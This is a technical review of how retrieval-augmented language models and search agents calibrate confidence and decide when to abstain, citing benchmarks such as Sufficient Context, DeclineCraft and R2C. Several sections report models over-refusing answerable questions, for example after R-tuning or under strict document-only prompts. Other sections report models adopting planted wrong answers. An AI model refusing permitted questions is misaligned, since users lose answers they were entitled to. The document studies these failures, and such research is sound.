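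Even badly calibrated agents often give their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li et al., 2025) found that when two open models stated a confidence of 90% to 94% on BrowseComp, at most 53% of their answers were right, but below 70% confidence almost none were. The paper's method therefore has the agent start again whenever its confidence is too low. Averaging about four attempts per question, gpt-oss-120b reached 52% accuracy this way, compared with 34% for a single attempt and 48% for a majority vote among ten.

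The search engine affects calibration too. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 of the BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Replacing keyword search with a stronger retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 56% to 70% and cut its calibration error from 13.5% to 9.1%. GPT-4.1 also improved, but its calibration error was still 55%. Six of the seven commercial models became better calibrated with the stronger retriever, while o3 became more accurate but also more overconfident.

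Confidence measures can also fail over long runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded four models' confidence during tasks of up to 50 steps. The stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some of the overconfidence appeared only late in a run, and averaging over all the steps hid it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods it tested, although the scores were still useful for ranking.

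### Leading models in 2026

The failure persists in some leading models, but how severe it is depends on the model and the task. Two models appear both in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of calibration, and in *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 very hard search questions:

| Model | Accuracy, ConfidenceBench | Calibration error, ConfidenceBench | Accuracy, LoHoSearch | Calibration error, LoHoSearch |
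| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 9% | 13% | 72% |

The table exaggerates the effect of searching. Overconfidence cannot produce a calibration error larger than the share of wrong answers, so the most it can produce in a model that gets 83% right is 17%. For Gemini on LoHoSearch, the limit is 87%. Zhao and colleagues had also removed questions that an earlier agent could answer repeatedly, and some models did not state their confidence as required.

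Models are not necessarily overconfident on hard questions. Assuming nearly all of the calibration error came from overconfidence, Gemini's average confidence was about 85% and Claude's about 47%, at almost the same accuracy. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on LoHoSearch, with 35% of its answers right, but its calibration error was 48%. Calibration also doesn't always improve with newer versions, since Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly worse calibrated than Opus 4.6.

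Ranking also helped on LoHoSearch. When Zhao and colleagues ran the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each question and kept its most confident answer, accuracy rose from 9% to 25%, which was higher than with majority voting.

The failure is milder in more ordinary document work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models answer 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Its stated confidence was the same in a separate quiz on reading charts, where it got 97% right. Its good calibration on the quiz therefore seems to reflect easy questions more than an ability to recognise its own mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the folder held only the relevant documents.

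When Sánchez added the rest of the documents to the folder, accuracy fell for all six models, by 4 to 18 percentage points. The test is small, and its only author works for the company Toryx. Sánchez also found that several conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. A 16-point gap between confidence and accuracy is probably too large to come from grading alone, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

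Strong models also still give up correct answers too easily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 answered 90 questions, once without tools and once with stored search results that could contain a wrong answer. When a model had been right without tools and then saw the wrong answer, it adopted the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases. The samples were small, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. Under Soudani and colleagues' fourth axiom, a system's uncertainty should rise in this situation, but in the small models it usually fell.

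A direct test would compare a leading model's calibration on the same questions with and without search. Kale attempted this and reported that web search raised GPT-5's ECE from 0.10 to 0.17 because the model became overconfident. But GPT-5 got 91% of those questions right with search, so overconfidence could not have raised its ECE above 0.09. Until someone repeats the comparison and reports consistent figures, it remains unclear how much of the overconfidence in leading models comes from the documents and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

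## Why do models refuse less often when given documents?

Documents make some questions answerable, so a model should refuse less often when it has them. But it may also start answering questions that the documents do not settle. Researchers have seen this in models from 2024 and 2025 but have not established the cause. It does not always happen. In a large test published in October 2026, a single search made most models much more likely to respond that they lacked an answer, although further searches undid part of the improvement.

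### What is sufficient context?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. To be plausible, an answer only has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

A text can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. Suppose someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the retriever returns "Ali lives in Paris." This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. The model may combine facts in this way, but it may not assume facts that the text doesn't support. For example, a text stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to establish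 where Bob was born.

Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which means that the text supports a particular answer specified in advance. Suppose the reference answer gives one musician's birthplace, but the retrieved page describes another musician with the same name. The page does not entail the reference answer, but it is sufficient because it supports a different answer. A live system can therefore check for sufficiency when the right answer is unknown.

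The drawback is that a passage can contain enough information to answer a question and still be false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with "Anne Archer". The prompt told three small models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models followed the instruction fairly well, because the false passage contained enough information to answer.

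### Sorting questions by their context

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand, then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of them. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 96%. An entailment model scored 83% even though it also had the reference answer, and a simple search for the reference answer in the text scored 81%.

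They then used Gemini to label questions from three datasets:

- FreshQA covers facts that change over time. Joren and colleagues used 452 of its questions, with web pages that the dataset's creators had chosen to support the answers. The context was sufficient for 77% of them.
- HotpotQA requires combining facts from Wikipedia. For a sample of 500 questions, the retriever supplied five passages each, and about 44% had sufficient context.
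- Musique chains together two to four simpler questions and comes with 20 text snippets per question. In a sample of 500, about 45% had sufficient context.

### How far did abstention fall?

Joren and colleagues report the share of questions on which three leading models of 2024 abstained:

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
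| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

They do not name the dataset where they report these figures, but elsewhere they give Gemini's 100% as a FreshQA result. If all the figures come from FreshQA, much of the fall is welcome. Training data often lacks recent facts, so abstaining without documents is reasonable. Given documents, a model that answered every question with sufficient context and no others would abstain on about 23% of the questions. Gemini's 18.6% is close to that, and Claude's 52% would be too cautious. GPT-4o's rate barely changed.

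The hand-labelled questions give clearer evidence of a problem. For the 52 with insufficient context, the models responded as follows:

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Gemini gave wrong answers to two in five of the questions it should probably have declined. But Joren and colleagues do not report how the models did on the same questions without documents, so the table cannot show that the documents caused the errors. Better retrieval would not have prevented every error, since Gemini was also wrong on 14% of the questions with sufficient context.

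Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident and therefore more likely to answer, but they did not test this. The idea fits the results of the *NOVA* study, in which irrelevant passages raised stated confidence, though that study used much smaller models.

### Does the problem persist in newer models?

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without a search tool. Half of the 1,188 questions had no proper answer because they concerned the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state).

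Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of appropriate abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report this seven-point drop as 12.8%, relative to the starting rate. Most of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without that model, the average drop is about 2.5 points. The abstention rate of Kimi K2, a much larger model, rose slightly.

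Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found the opposite effect in 27 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash but none of the flagship models of late 2026. They gave the models a March 2025 copy of a wiki about the video game Minecraft. Of their 1,000 questions, 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later. In the prompt, they told the models to refuse if neither the documents nor their own knowledge contained the answer.

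One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the correct answer was 4. The retrieved pages were written before copper armor existed and listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item, so it would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues counted only replies like Gemma's as correct abstentions, because old documents cannot establish that something does not exist today.

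They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 40 configurations. In the table, "one search" supplies five passages, and "repeated search" lets the model ask for up to two more rounds. The figures are the rates of correct abstention on the 300 unanswerable questions:

| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
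| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% |

Some of the gain from one search reflects a change in how models declined. If flat denials that the item exists also count as abstentions, the average rises from 49.5% without documents to 70.2% with one search, a gain of 21 points instead of 39. The models also refused fewer of the 700 answerable questions, about 3% with one search compared with 9% without documents. Retrieval therefore improved decisions both to decline and to answer. Over all 1,000 questions, the average refusal rate rose from about 12% to 19%.

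The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement with Xie and colleagues. A model can identify a question about the winner of a future World Cup as unanswerable without searching, and pages about past tournaments only distract it. A question about copper horse armor looks ordinary until the model is given a page that lists every kind of horse armor except copper. The models also had more room to improve in the Minecraft test, where they started at 17% rather than 55%.

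### Why does more searching hurt?

The repeated searches in the Minecraft test significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised average accuracy on the answerable questions by less than one point. For example, Thakur and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B about the varieties of a creature called the Sulfur Cube, which the old wiki did not mention. Without documents, the model invented three varieties. After one search, it correctly abstained. After more searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, claimed that this was another name for the Sulfur Cube, and described the wrong creature.

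Extra text alone may cause some of the drop in correct abstention. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered the average rate of correct abstention across 11 models from 56.8% to 51.7%. Repeated search lowered it further, to 44.9%, but that procedure also changed the search terms and had the model judge whether its context was sufficient, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of extra text.

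Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained correctly on only 16% to 20% of the questions when every document seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when every document indicated there was none. Documents indicating there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the retrieved text. People write about what they know far more often than about what nobody knows, so a search for an unanswerable question tends to return material that looks like an answer.

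This explanation is more specific than a general rise in confidence, but the comparison used different questions, some of which may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues also added artificial documents stating that a question had no answer, average abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suspect that the retriever ranked many of these documents too low or that other documents outnumbered them.

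Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect how often a model refuses. When Xie and colleagues put several answerable questions before an unanswerable one, GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain. After a run of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. Testing each question in a new conversation would miss this effect.

### Why not refuse whenever the context is insufficient?

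An operator who withheld answers whenever a second model judged the context insufficient would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where an automatic rater had labelled the context insufficient.

When GPT-4o was tested on HotpotQA, about 44 of every 100 questions had sufficient context, and it answered about 32 of those correctly. It also answered about 33 of the other 56 correctly. Refusing all 56 would halve the number of correct answers, from about 65 to 32, and prevent at most 23 wrong ones.

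Joren and colleagues believe that most of these correct answers came from what the models had learned in training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year. Sometimes the text supplied one missing fact and the model could supply the rest, or the automatic rater had mislabelled the context. On the hand-labelled questions, which they had selected to depend on the context, models were right in only 8% to 23% of the cases where the context was insufficient. A strict rule would therefore lose far fewer correct answers in a service whose questions are like those, such as one about a company's private records.

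Telling the model to use only the documents has a similar drawback, because the model also refuses more answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tried such a prompt on nine configurations of open models, with one retrieved passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, which let them draw on their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. The single passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the stricter prompt had to refuse many of them.

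GPT-4o was too cautious in a different test. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages to introduce flaws such as contradictions and missing facts, some mild enough that a model should still have answered. With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other.

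### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues propose using the sufficiency label as one piece of evidence and the model's own confidence as another. They fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + d·s))

Here c is the model's confidence and s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it is not. The weights a, b and d come from answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose they are 3, −4 and −1. An answer with 90% confidence then has a 17% chance of being wrong if its context is sufficient and a 35% chance if it is not. An operator who withholds every answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong would release this answer in the first case and withhold it in the second.

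For open models, Joren and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model repeatedly whether they were correct. This would have been too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. FLAMe, a smaller model than Gemini, supplied the sufficiency labels.

Combining confidence with the sufficiency label raised the accuracy of released answers by 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than five points when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 2 27B gained more than ten, but only at strict thresholds that withheld many answers. On Musique, the label had a weight of zero in the regression for Gemma, so it added nothing. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence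 alone identified most of the errors the method could predict.

Operators can use this method with a commercial model and adjust the threshold without retraining anything. But it requires a second model to read every context, and a false passage like the one about "Anne Archer" would still count as sufficient.

### Can prompts or training teach a model to refuse?

Xie and colleagues found that adding examples of good refusals to the prompt raised average abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones only slightly, from 71.4% to 69.6%. If a new correct refusal counts as much as a lost correct answer, the examples do more good than harm when more than about 12% of a service's questions are unanswerable.

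Training has given less consistent results. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from Musique or HotpotQA, after replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know". In one version they chose those questions at random, and in another they chose only questions with insufficient context. They expected the model to abstain more often, but it did so less often:

| Model, with documents | Musique: abstained | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
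| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 11.8% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| "I don't know" for random questions | 1.2% | 75.8% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 2.2% | 74.8% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

*Sufficient Context* says in its introduction that fine-tuning can make Mistral abstain more often. This is true only in comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary answers, which never abstained. The way Joren and colleagues chose the final models may have contributed to the low rate of abstention. Training was unstable, and they kept whichever version gave the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely refuse.

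Other researchers have trained models that refuse far more often, but these models also refuse questions they could answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, whose training rewards it for answering only from retrieved documents. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, while the model it was built from abstained on 35.7%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The test was somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it gave credit for answers from memory, which the model was trained not to give.

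### Do models know when they don't know?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, studied refusal in small open models by controlling what the model knew and what the documents contained. They first asked the model each question repeatedly without documents. If it usually answered correctly, they classed the question as one it should answer, and otherwise as one it should refuse. They then supplied passages, varying how many were helpful and how many were irrelevant.

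Without documents, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 3% of the questions. It refused 36% when given ten irrelevant passages and none when given one helpful passage among nine irrelevant ones. With only irrelevant passages, it refused 36% of the questions it should have answered, a mistake Zhou and colleagues call over-refusal, but only 26% of those it should have refused.

The Brier score measures calibration as the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Confidence here was the agreement among 16 sampled answers. Excluding refusals, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one of the ten was helpful. The models' confidence was therefore fairly well calibrated when the search succeeded, but poorly calibrated when it failed and calibration was most needed.

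Zhou and colleagues next trained the models to refuse. One method, R-tuning, teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, with no documents in the training prompts. The other method, in-context fine-tuning, puts passages into the training prompts. In one version all the passages were irrelevant, and the model learned to answer if it already knew the answer and to refuse if it did not. In another, helpful and irrelevant passages appeared together and the model always learned to answer. The results for Qwen with ten irrelevant passages were:

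| Training | Refused when it should answer | Refused when it should refuse | Correct answers and proper refusals | Overall Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 26% | 29% | 0.325 |
| R-tuning | 68% | 65% | 46% | 0.408 |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27% | 54% | 62% | 0.216 |
| In-context, mixed passages | 0% | 0% | 43% | 0.189 |

R-tuning made the model refuse to answer about two thirds of the questions, whether or not it knew the answer. Training with irrelevant passages worked much better. The best-calibrated model never refused, so better calibration does not necessarily lead to better refusals.

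The training also made the model perform worse when retrieval worked. With one helpful passage among the ten, the original model answered correctly or refused properly 86% of the time, compared with 83% after R-tuning and 79% after training with irrelevant passages. The last figure may be unfairly low, because Zhou and colleagues kept the labels based on what the model knew without documents. Still, an operator with a good retriever could make the system worse by training the model to refuse.

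### Choosing between memory and documents

To reduce over-refusal, Zhou and colleagues combined the trained models with a two-stage check. The system measures the model's uncertainty about a question without documents, then how much the documents change it. If the model was confident without the documents and becomes much less certain with them, the documents are probably unhelpful, and the system can use the model's answer from memory. The system considers withholding an answer only when neither memory nor the documents seem reliable, and it uses a threshold to decide.

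When given ten irrelevant passages, the model trained on such passages answered correctly or refused properly 73% of the time under this scheme, compared with 67% under a single confidence threshold. Its over-refusal rate fell from 46% to 18%, and the rate for the model without refusal training fell from 77% to 28%.

These conditions favour the method, because falling back on the model's memory is the right choice when every passage is irrelevant. For facts that change, the method has the same weakness as the fallback rule in *NOVA*. A recent page that contradicts the model's memory could raise the model's uncertainty just as an irrelevant page does, and the system might then release the outdated answer.

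## How can a system estimate that a particular answer is wrong?

A system can change something about how it produced an answer and check whether the answer stays the same. It can also feed signals from the language model into a second, smaller model, trained on answers marked right or wrong to detect which signals tend to accompany errors. In the best published tests, these methods scored a right answer above a wrong one 82% to 88% of the time. But most of the tests used small models, and most measured only how well the scores rank answers, not whether an operator can read them as probabilities.

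### Asking the model to reconsider

Chen and colleagues defined the basic task in 2024: for each RAG answer, decide whether to keep or discard it. Their method, counterfactual prompting, has the model suppose that its answer is wrong and try again. It uses two prompts:

- The quality prompt tells the model to assume that its answer is wrong because the passages it relied on were poor, and to select passages again.
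- The usage prompt tells the model to assume that it misused the passages, and to read them again carefully.

Each prompt counts as a vote to keep the original answer if the new answer matches it, and as a vote to discard it otherwise. When the votes differ, the system uses a fusion step. It tells the model that its answer is probably wrong, names the fault from the prompt that changed the answer, and asks the model whether to keep or discard the original. In another version, the model states a probability for each new answer, and the system follows the vote with the higher probability.

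For the earlier question about revival meetings, ChatGPT repeated its answer with an extra detail under the usage prompt, which counted as a vote to keep the answer. Under the quality prompt, it replied that the passages did not give the purpose of the meetings, which counted as a vote to discard it. The fusion step discarded the answer, although ChatGPT had given it a 95% chance of being right.

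The method assumes that a model with good evidence will keep its answer. But both prompts state that the answer is wrong, so the model may also abandon correct answers.

### How many right answers does the filter lose?

To test the method, Chen and colleagues used 7,785 questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, with three retrieved passages each. They counted an answer as correct if it closely matched the reference answer or contained it. On TriviaQA, 2,234 of ChatGPT's answers (28.7%) were wrong. The published percentages imply the following counts after filtering:

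| ChatGPT on TriviaQA | Kept | Discarded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 4,407 | 1,144 | 5,551 |
| Wrong | 774 | 1,460 | 2,234 |
| Total | 5,181 | 2,604 | 7,785 |

Chen and colleagues report four measures:

- Selective risk, which they call risk, is 774 / 5,181 = 14.94%.
- Carefulness is the share of wrong answers that the system discards: 1,460 / 2,234 = 65.4%.
- Alignment is the share of all decisions that are right: (4,407 + 1,460) / 7,785 = 75.4%.
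- Coverage is 5,181 / 7,785 = 66.55%.

The filter nearly halved the error rate among released answers, but 44% of the answers it discarded were correct. Risk and carefulness do not count that loss, in line with Chen and colleagues' view that a needless refusal is harmless. Alignment, which does count it, was only four points higher than the 71.3% that keeping every answer would have given.

A simpler method did almost as well. It uses one prompt, which tells the model to answer if it can do so from the passages or its own knowledge, and otherwise to reply "Unknown". For ChatGPT, the two methods compare as follows:

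| Questions | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers released | Correct answers discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 28.7% | 2,234 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | "Unknown" prompt | 75.5% | 16.2% | 954 | 628 |
| TriviaQA | Counterfactual prompts | 66.6% | 14.9% | 774 | 1,144 |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 50.6% | 1,825 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | "Unknown" prompt | 65.3% | 34.7% | 818 | 247 |
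| Natural Questions | Counterfactual prompts | 53.2% | 35.2% | 677 | 540 |

On TriviaQA, the counterfactual prompts kept 180 fewer wrong answers than the simple prompt, but 696 fewer answers overall. If each discarded answer goes to a person for checking, the extra caution is worthwhile only when avoiding one wrong answer justifies about four more referrals. On Natural Questions, the counterfactual prompts kept 434 fewer answers than the simple prompt and still had a slightly higher selective risk, so discarding 434 of the simple prompt's answers at random would have worked slightly better.

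The results were better with Mistral 7B, which rarely replied "Unknown" on its own. On Natural Questions, its selective risk was 38% with the counterfactual prompts and 43% with the simple prompt. With the counterfactual prompts, the system released 793 fewer answers in total and 434 fewer wrong ones, so wrong answers made up more than half of the reduction.

Because the methods keep different numbers of answers, one may have a lower risk only because it discards more. AUROC gives a fairer comparison. For a score with only two values, keep and discard, it equals the average of the share of correct answers kept and the share of wrong answers discarded. By this calculation, with ChatGPT, counterfactual prompting scores 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on Natural Questions, and the simple prompt scores 0.73 and 0.71. With Mistral, counterfactual prompting scores slightly higher, at 0.67 and 0.63 against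 0.64 and 0.61.

Chen and colleagues also tested each prompt separately on a subset of TriviaQA. Their percentages imply that the subset had 200 questions and 66 wrong answers. The quality prompt alone kept 105 answers, 11 of them wrong, and the usage prompt alone kept 142, 26 of them wrong. Using both kept 118, 16 of them wrong, so the fusion step is mainly a compromise between a strict filter and a lenient one. Chen and colleagues think that ChatGPT gives in to the quality prompt because it cannot judge the passages itself.

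The filter cannot make up for poor retrieval. When Chen and colleagues switched Mistral to a weaker retriever on Natural Questions, 71% of its answers were wrong. The filter released 43% of the answers, and 56% of those were still wrong.

Each answer needs two extra calls to the model, and a third when the votes differ. The method works less well on long answers, because the system has to decide whether two of them are the same. The main limitation for an operator is that the method gives a decision without a probability. The operator can make the filter stricter by repeating the prompts for more rounds, but cannot set one threshold for questions about opening hours and another for questions about benefit deadlines.

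### Turning the prompts into a probability

*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the two prompts to produce a confidence score. The systems it uses retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as the link between a film and its director. The model answers once normally and once under each counterfactual prompt. A fourth prompt merges equivalent answers and scores each distinct answer by its share of the three. If two of the three answers are "Italian", that answer gets a confidence of 0.67.

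The published formula also multiplies this share by a stability factor, meant to lower the score when an answer's probability varies between prompts. But the fourth prompt includes an instruction to assign the same probabilities to all three prompts. If the model follows it, the factor is always 1 and the method is just a vote. The winning answer's confidence can then be only 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the operator has few thresholds to choose from.

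With GPT-3.5, the method had an ECE of 0.055 to 0.196 on four sets of questions, compared with 0.433 to 0.908 for a standard knowledge-graph system. The counterfactual prompts accounted for only a small part of this improvement. When Ren and colleagues removed both prompts, ECE was 0.134 to 0.245, so 82% to 89% of the improvement remained. The standard system was also extremely inaccurate. Only 3% of its answers were right on one set, so almost any confidence it expressed there would have been too high.

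A better comparison is with Chen and colleagues' original method, which had an ECE of 0.084 to 0.302 when Ren and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 on the same four question sets. The new version was better on all four. The Llama 3 comparison is less reliable because the published results for Chen and colleagues' method and another baseline match in 13 of 16 values, which suggests a copying error.

### Disturbing the search itself

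Counterfactual prompts leave the retrieved passages unchanged, so they cannot show whether a different search would have led to a different answer. This limitation matters most in multi-step systems, such as search agents, where a poor query at the second step can misdirect every later step.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* introduces a method for such systems called R2C (Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency). The system first answers in the normal way and records each step. It then produces up to ten further answers, each time choosing one of three disturbances at random:

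- Query paraphrasing rewords the search query at a randomly chosen step, which may bring back different documents.
- Critical rethinking tells the model at a random step that the information so far is unhelpful or misleading, and has it write a new query.
- Answer validation goes to the last step, summarises the retrieved documents, and has the model check whether they support the answer and whether it addresses the question. If the answer fails, the model starts searching again.

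After the disturbance, the system continues normally to a new answer. Confidence is the share of new answers that match the original:

confidence = matching answers / new answers

In one example, the question is which team Horace Grant's twin brother joined after the 1992–93 basketball season. The system first answered Orlando Magic, but disturbed runs also produced the answers Portland Trail Blazers and Seattle SuperSonics. If four of ten runs had produced Orlando Magic, the confidence would have been 0.4.

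The researchers tested R2C on 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and Musique, using five multi-step systems built on Qwen 2.5 7B. Because every method scored the same systems on the same questions, their average AUROCs are directly comparable:

| Method | What it does | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R2C | Disturbs a step and continues | 0.820 |
| P(true) | Uses the probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.767 |
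| Reasoning consistency | Restarts from a random step without a disturbance | 0.765 |
| Self-consistency | Starts again from the beginning | 0.743 |
| EigV | Estimates how many meanings the sampled answers contain | 0.684 |
| Semantic entropy | Measures the spread of meanings using token probabilities | 0.575 |
| Predictive entropy | Measures the spread of sampled answers using token probabilities | 0.488 |

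R2C ranked first in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. Predictive entropy was worse than guessing, which fits the earlier evidence that adding documents makes token probabilities misleading. R2C beat reasoning consistency by more than five points. Both methods restart partway through a run, so this gap is good evidence that the disturbances help. R2C also retrieved about 25 different documents per question, against 16 for reasoning consistency, so agreement among its answers reflects a wider range of evidence.

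R2C takes a lot of computation because each new answer can involve several searches. However, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77 with three answers and roughly 700 generated tokens, while reasoning consistency and self-consistency needed ten answers and about 1,700 tokens to do as well. The system can generate the new answers in parallel, which limits the delay for the user.

The scores helped with abstention too, but less than the headline figure suggests. The right decision is to release correct answers and withhold wrong ones, and R2C made it 80% of the time on average. Most answers in these tests were wrong, so a system that always abstained would also have scored well:

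| Dataset | Right decisions, R2C | Right decisions, always abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA | 79% | 63% |
| HotpotQA | 75% | 66% |
| Musique | 87% | 87% |

On Musique, where the five systems answered only 10% to 17% of the questions correctly, R2C offered almost no advantage over a system that never answered. R2C was clearly useful on the other two datasets.

Confidence can also help choose between systems. For each question, the researchers added up the R2C scores of matching answers from the five systems and returned the answer with the highest total. This got 39.9% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% for the best single system. Choosing a correct answer whenever any of the five systems gave one would have got 47.4% right.

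R2C also worked with Gemma 2 9B (AUROC 0.81) and GPT-4o mini (0.83). The GPT-4o mini figure is based partly on very few correct answers, since one of the systems using that model got only 2% of the Musique questions right, or about ten out of 500. All the tests required an exact match with a reference answer, so some sound answers with different wording probably counted as errors. The answers were short names or facts, and it is harder to judge whether two long legal answers agree.

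### Learning from marked answers

An operator who has many answers already marked right or wrong can use them to train a small model to predict when the main model will fail. This takes work in advance but can save a lot of computation later.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* estimates confidence in an answer from the retrieved passages. A small neural network learns to predict how useful each passage will be to a particular answering model. Another language model supplies the training labels by judging whether the answering model's answers are accurate. For a new question, the network scores each passage, and the highest score becomes the confidence in the answer. If five passages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.85, the confidence is 0.85.

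Using the maximum makes sense when one good passage is enough to answer the question. But the other four passages could contradict the best one without lowering the score. The score also measures the passages more than the answer, so it can stay high when the model misreads a passage it usually handles well.

The method's main advantage is that it takes little compute. The network only has to score five passages, whereas sampling ten answers takes many runs of a large model. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* reports that it roughly matches or outperforms the more compute-intensive sampling methods. But the operator needs a separate network for each model and task, so replacing the model means collecting new labels.

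A second approach examines the weights that components called attention heads assign to the earlier text as the model generates each token. These weights give some indication of which text the model is using. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) compared each head's attention to a retrieved passage with its attention to the retrieved text and the answer so far. They averaged these "lookback ratios" over the answer and used them in a logistic regression. In an earlier step, their system filters the passages with a conformal threshold.

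GPT-3.5 labelled Llama 3 8B's answers as consistent or inconsistent with the context, so the score is closer to a measure of faithfulness than of correctness.

Geissler and colleagues used Natural Questions and 12 datasets from RAGBench, a collection of questions from fields such as medicine, finance and customer support. They divided the datasets into four groups, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on all four. The AUROC reached 0.77 when the training and test questions came from the same group, but fell by as much as 16% when they came from different groups.

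An AUROC of 0.77 does not mean that the classifier catches 77% of inconsistent answers, because that share depends on the threshold. The paper's abstract, however, describes the result as detecting them "with a chance of up to 77%".

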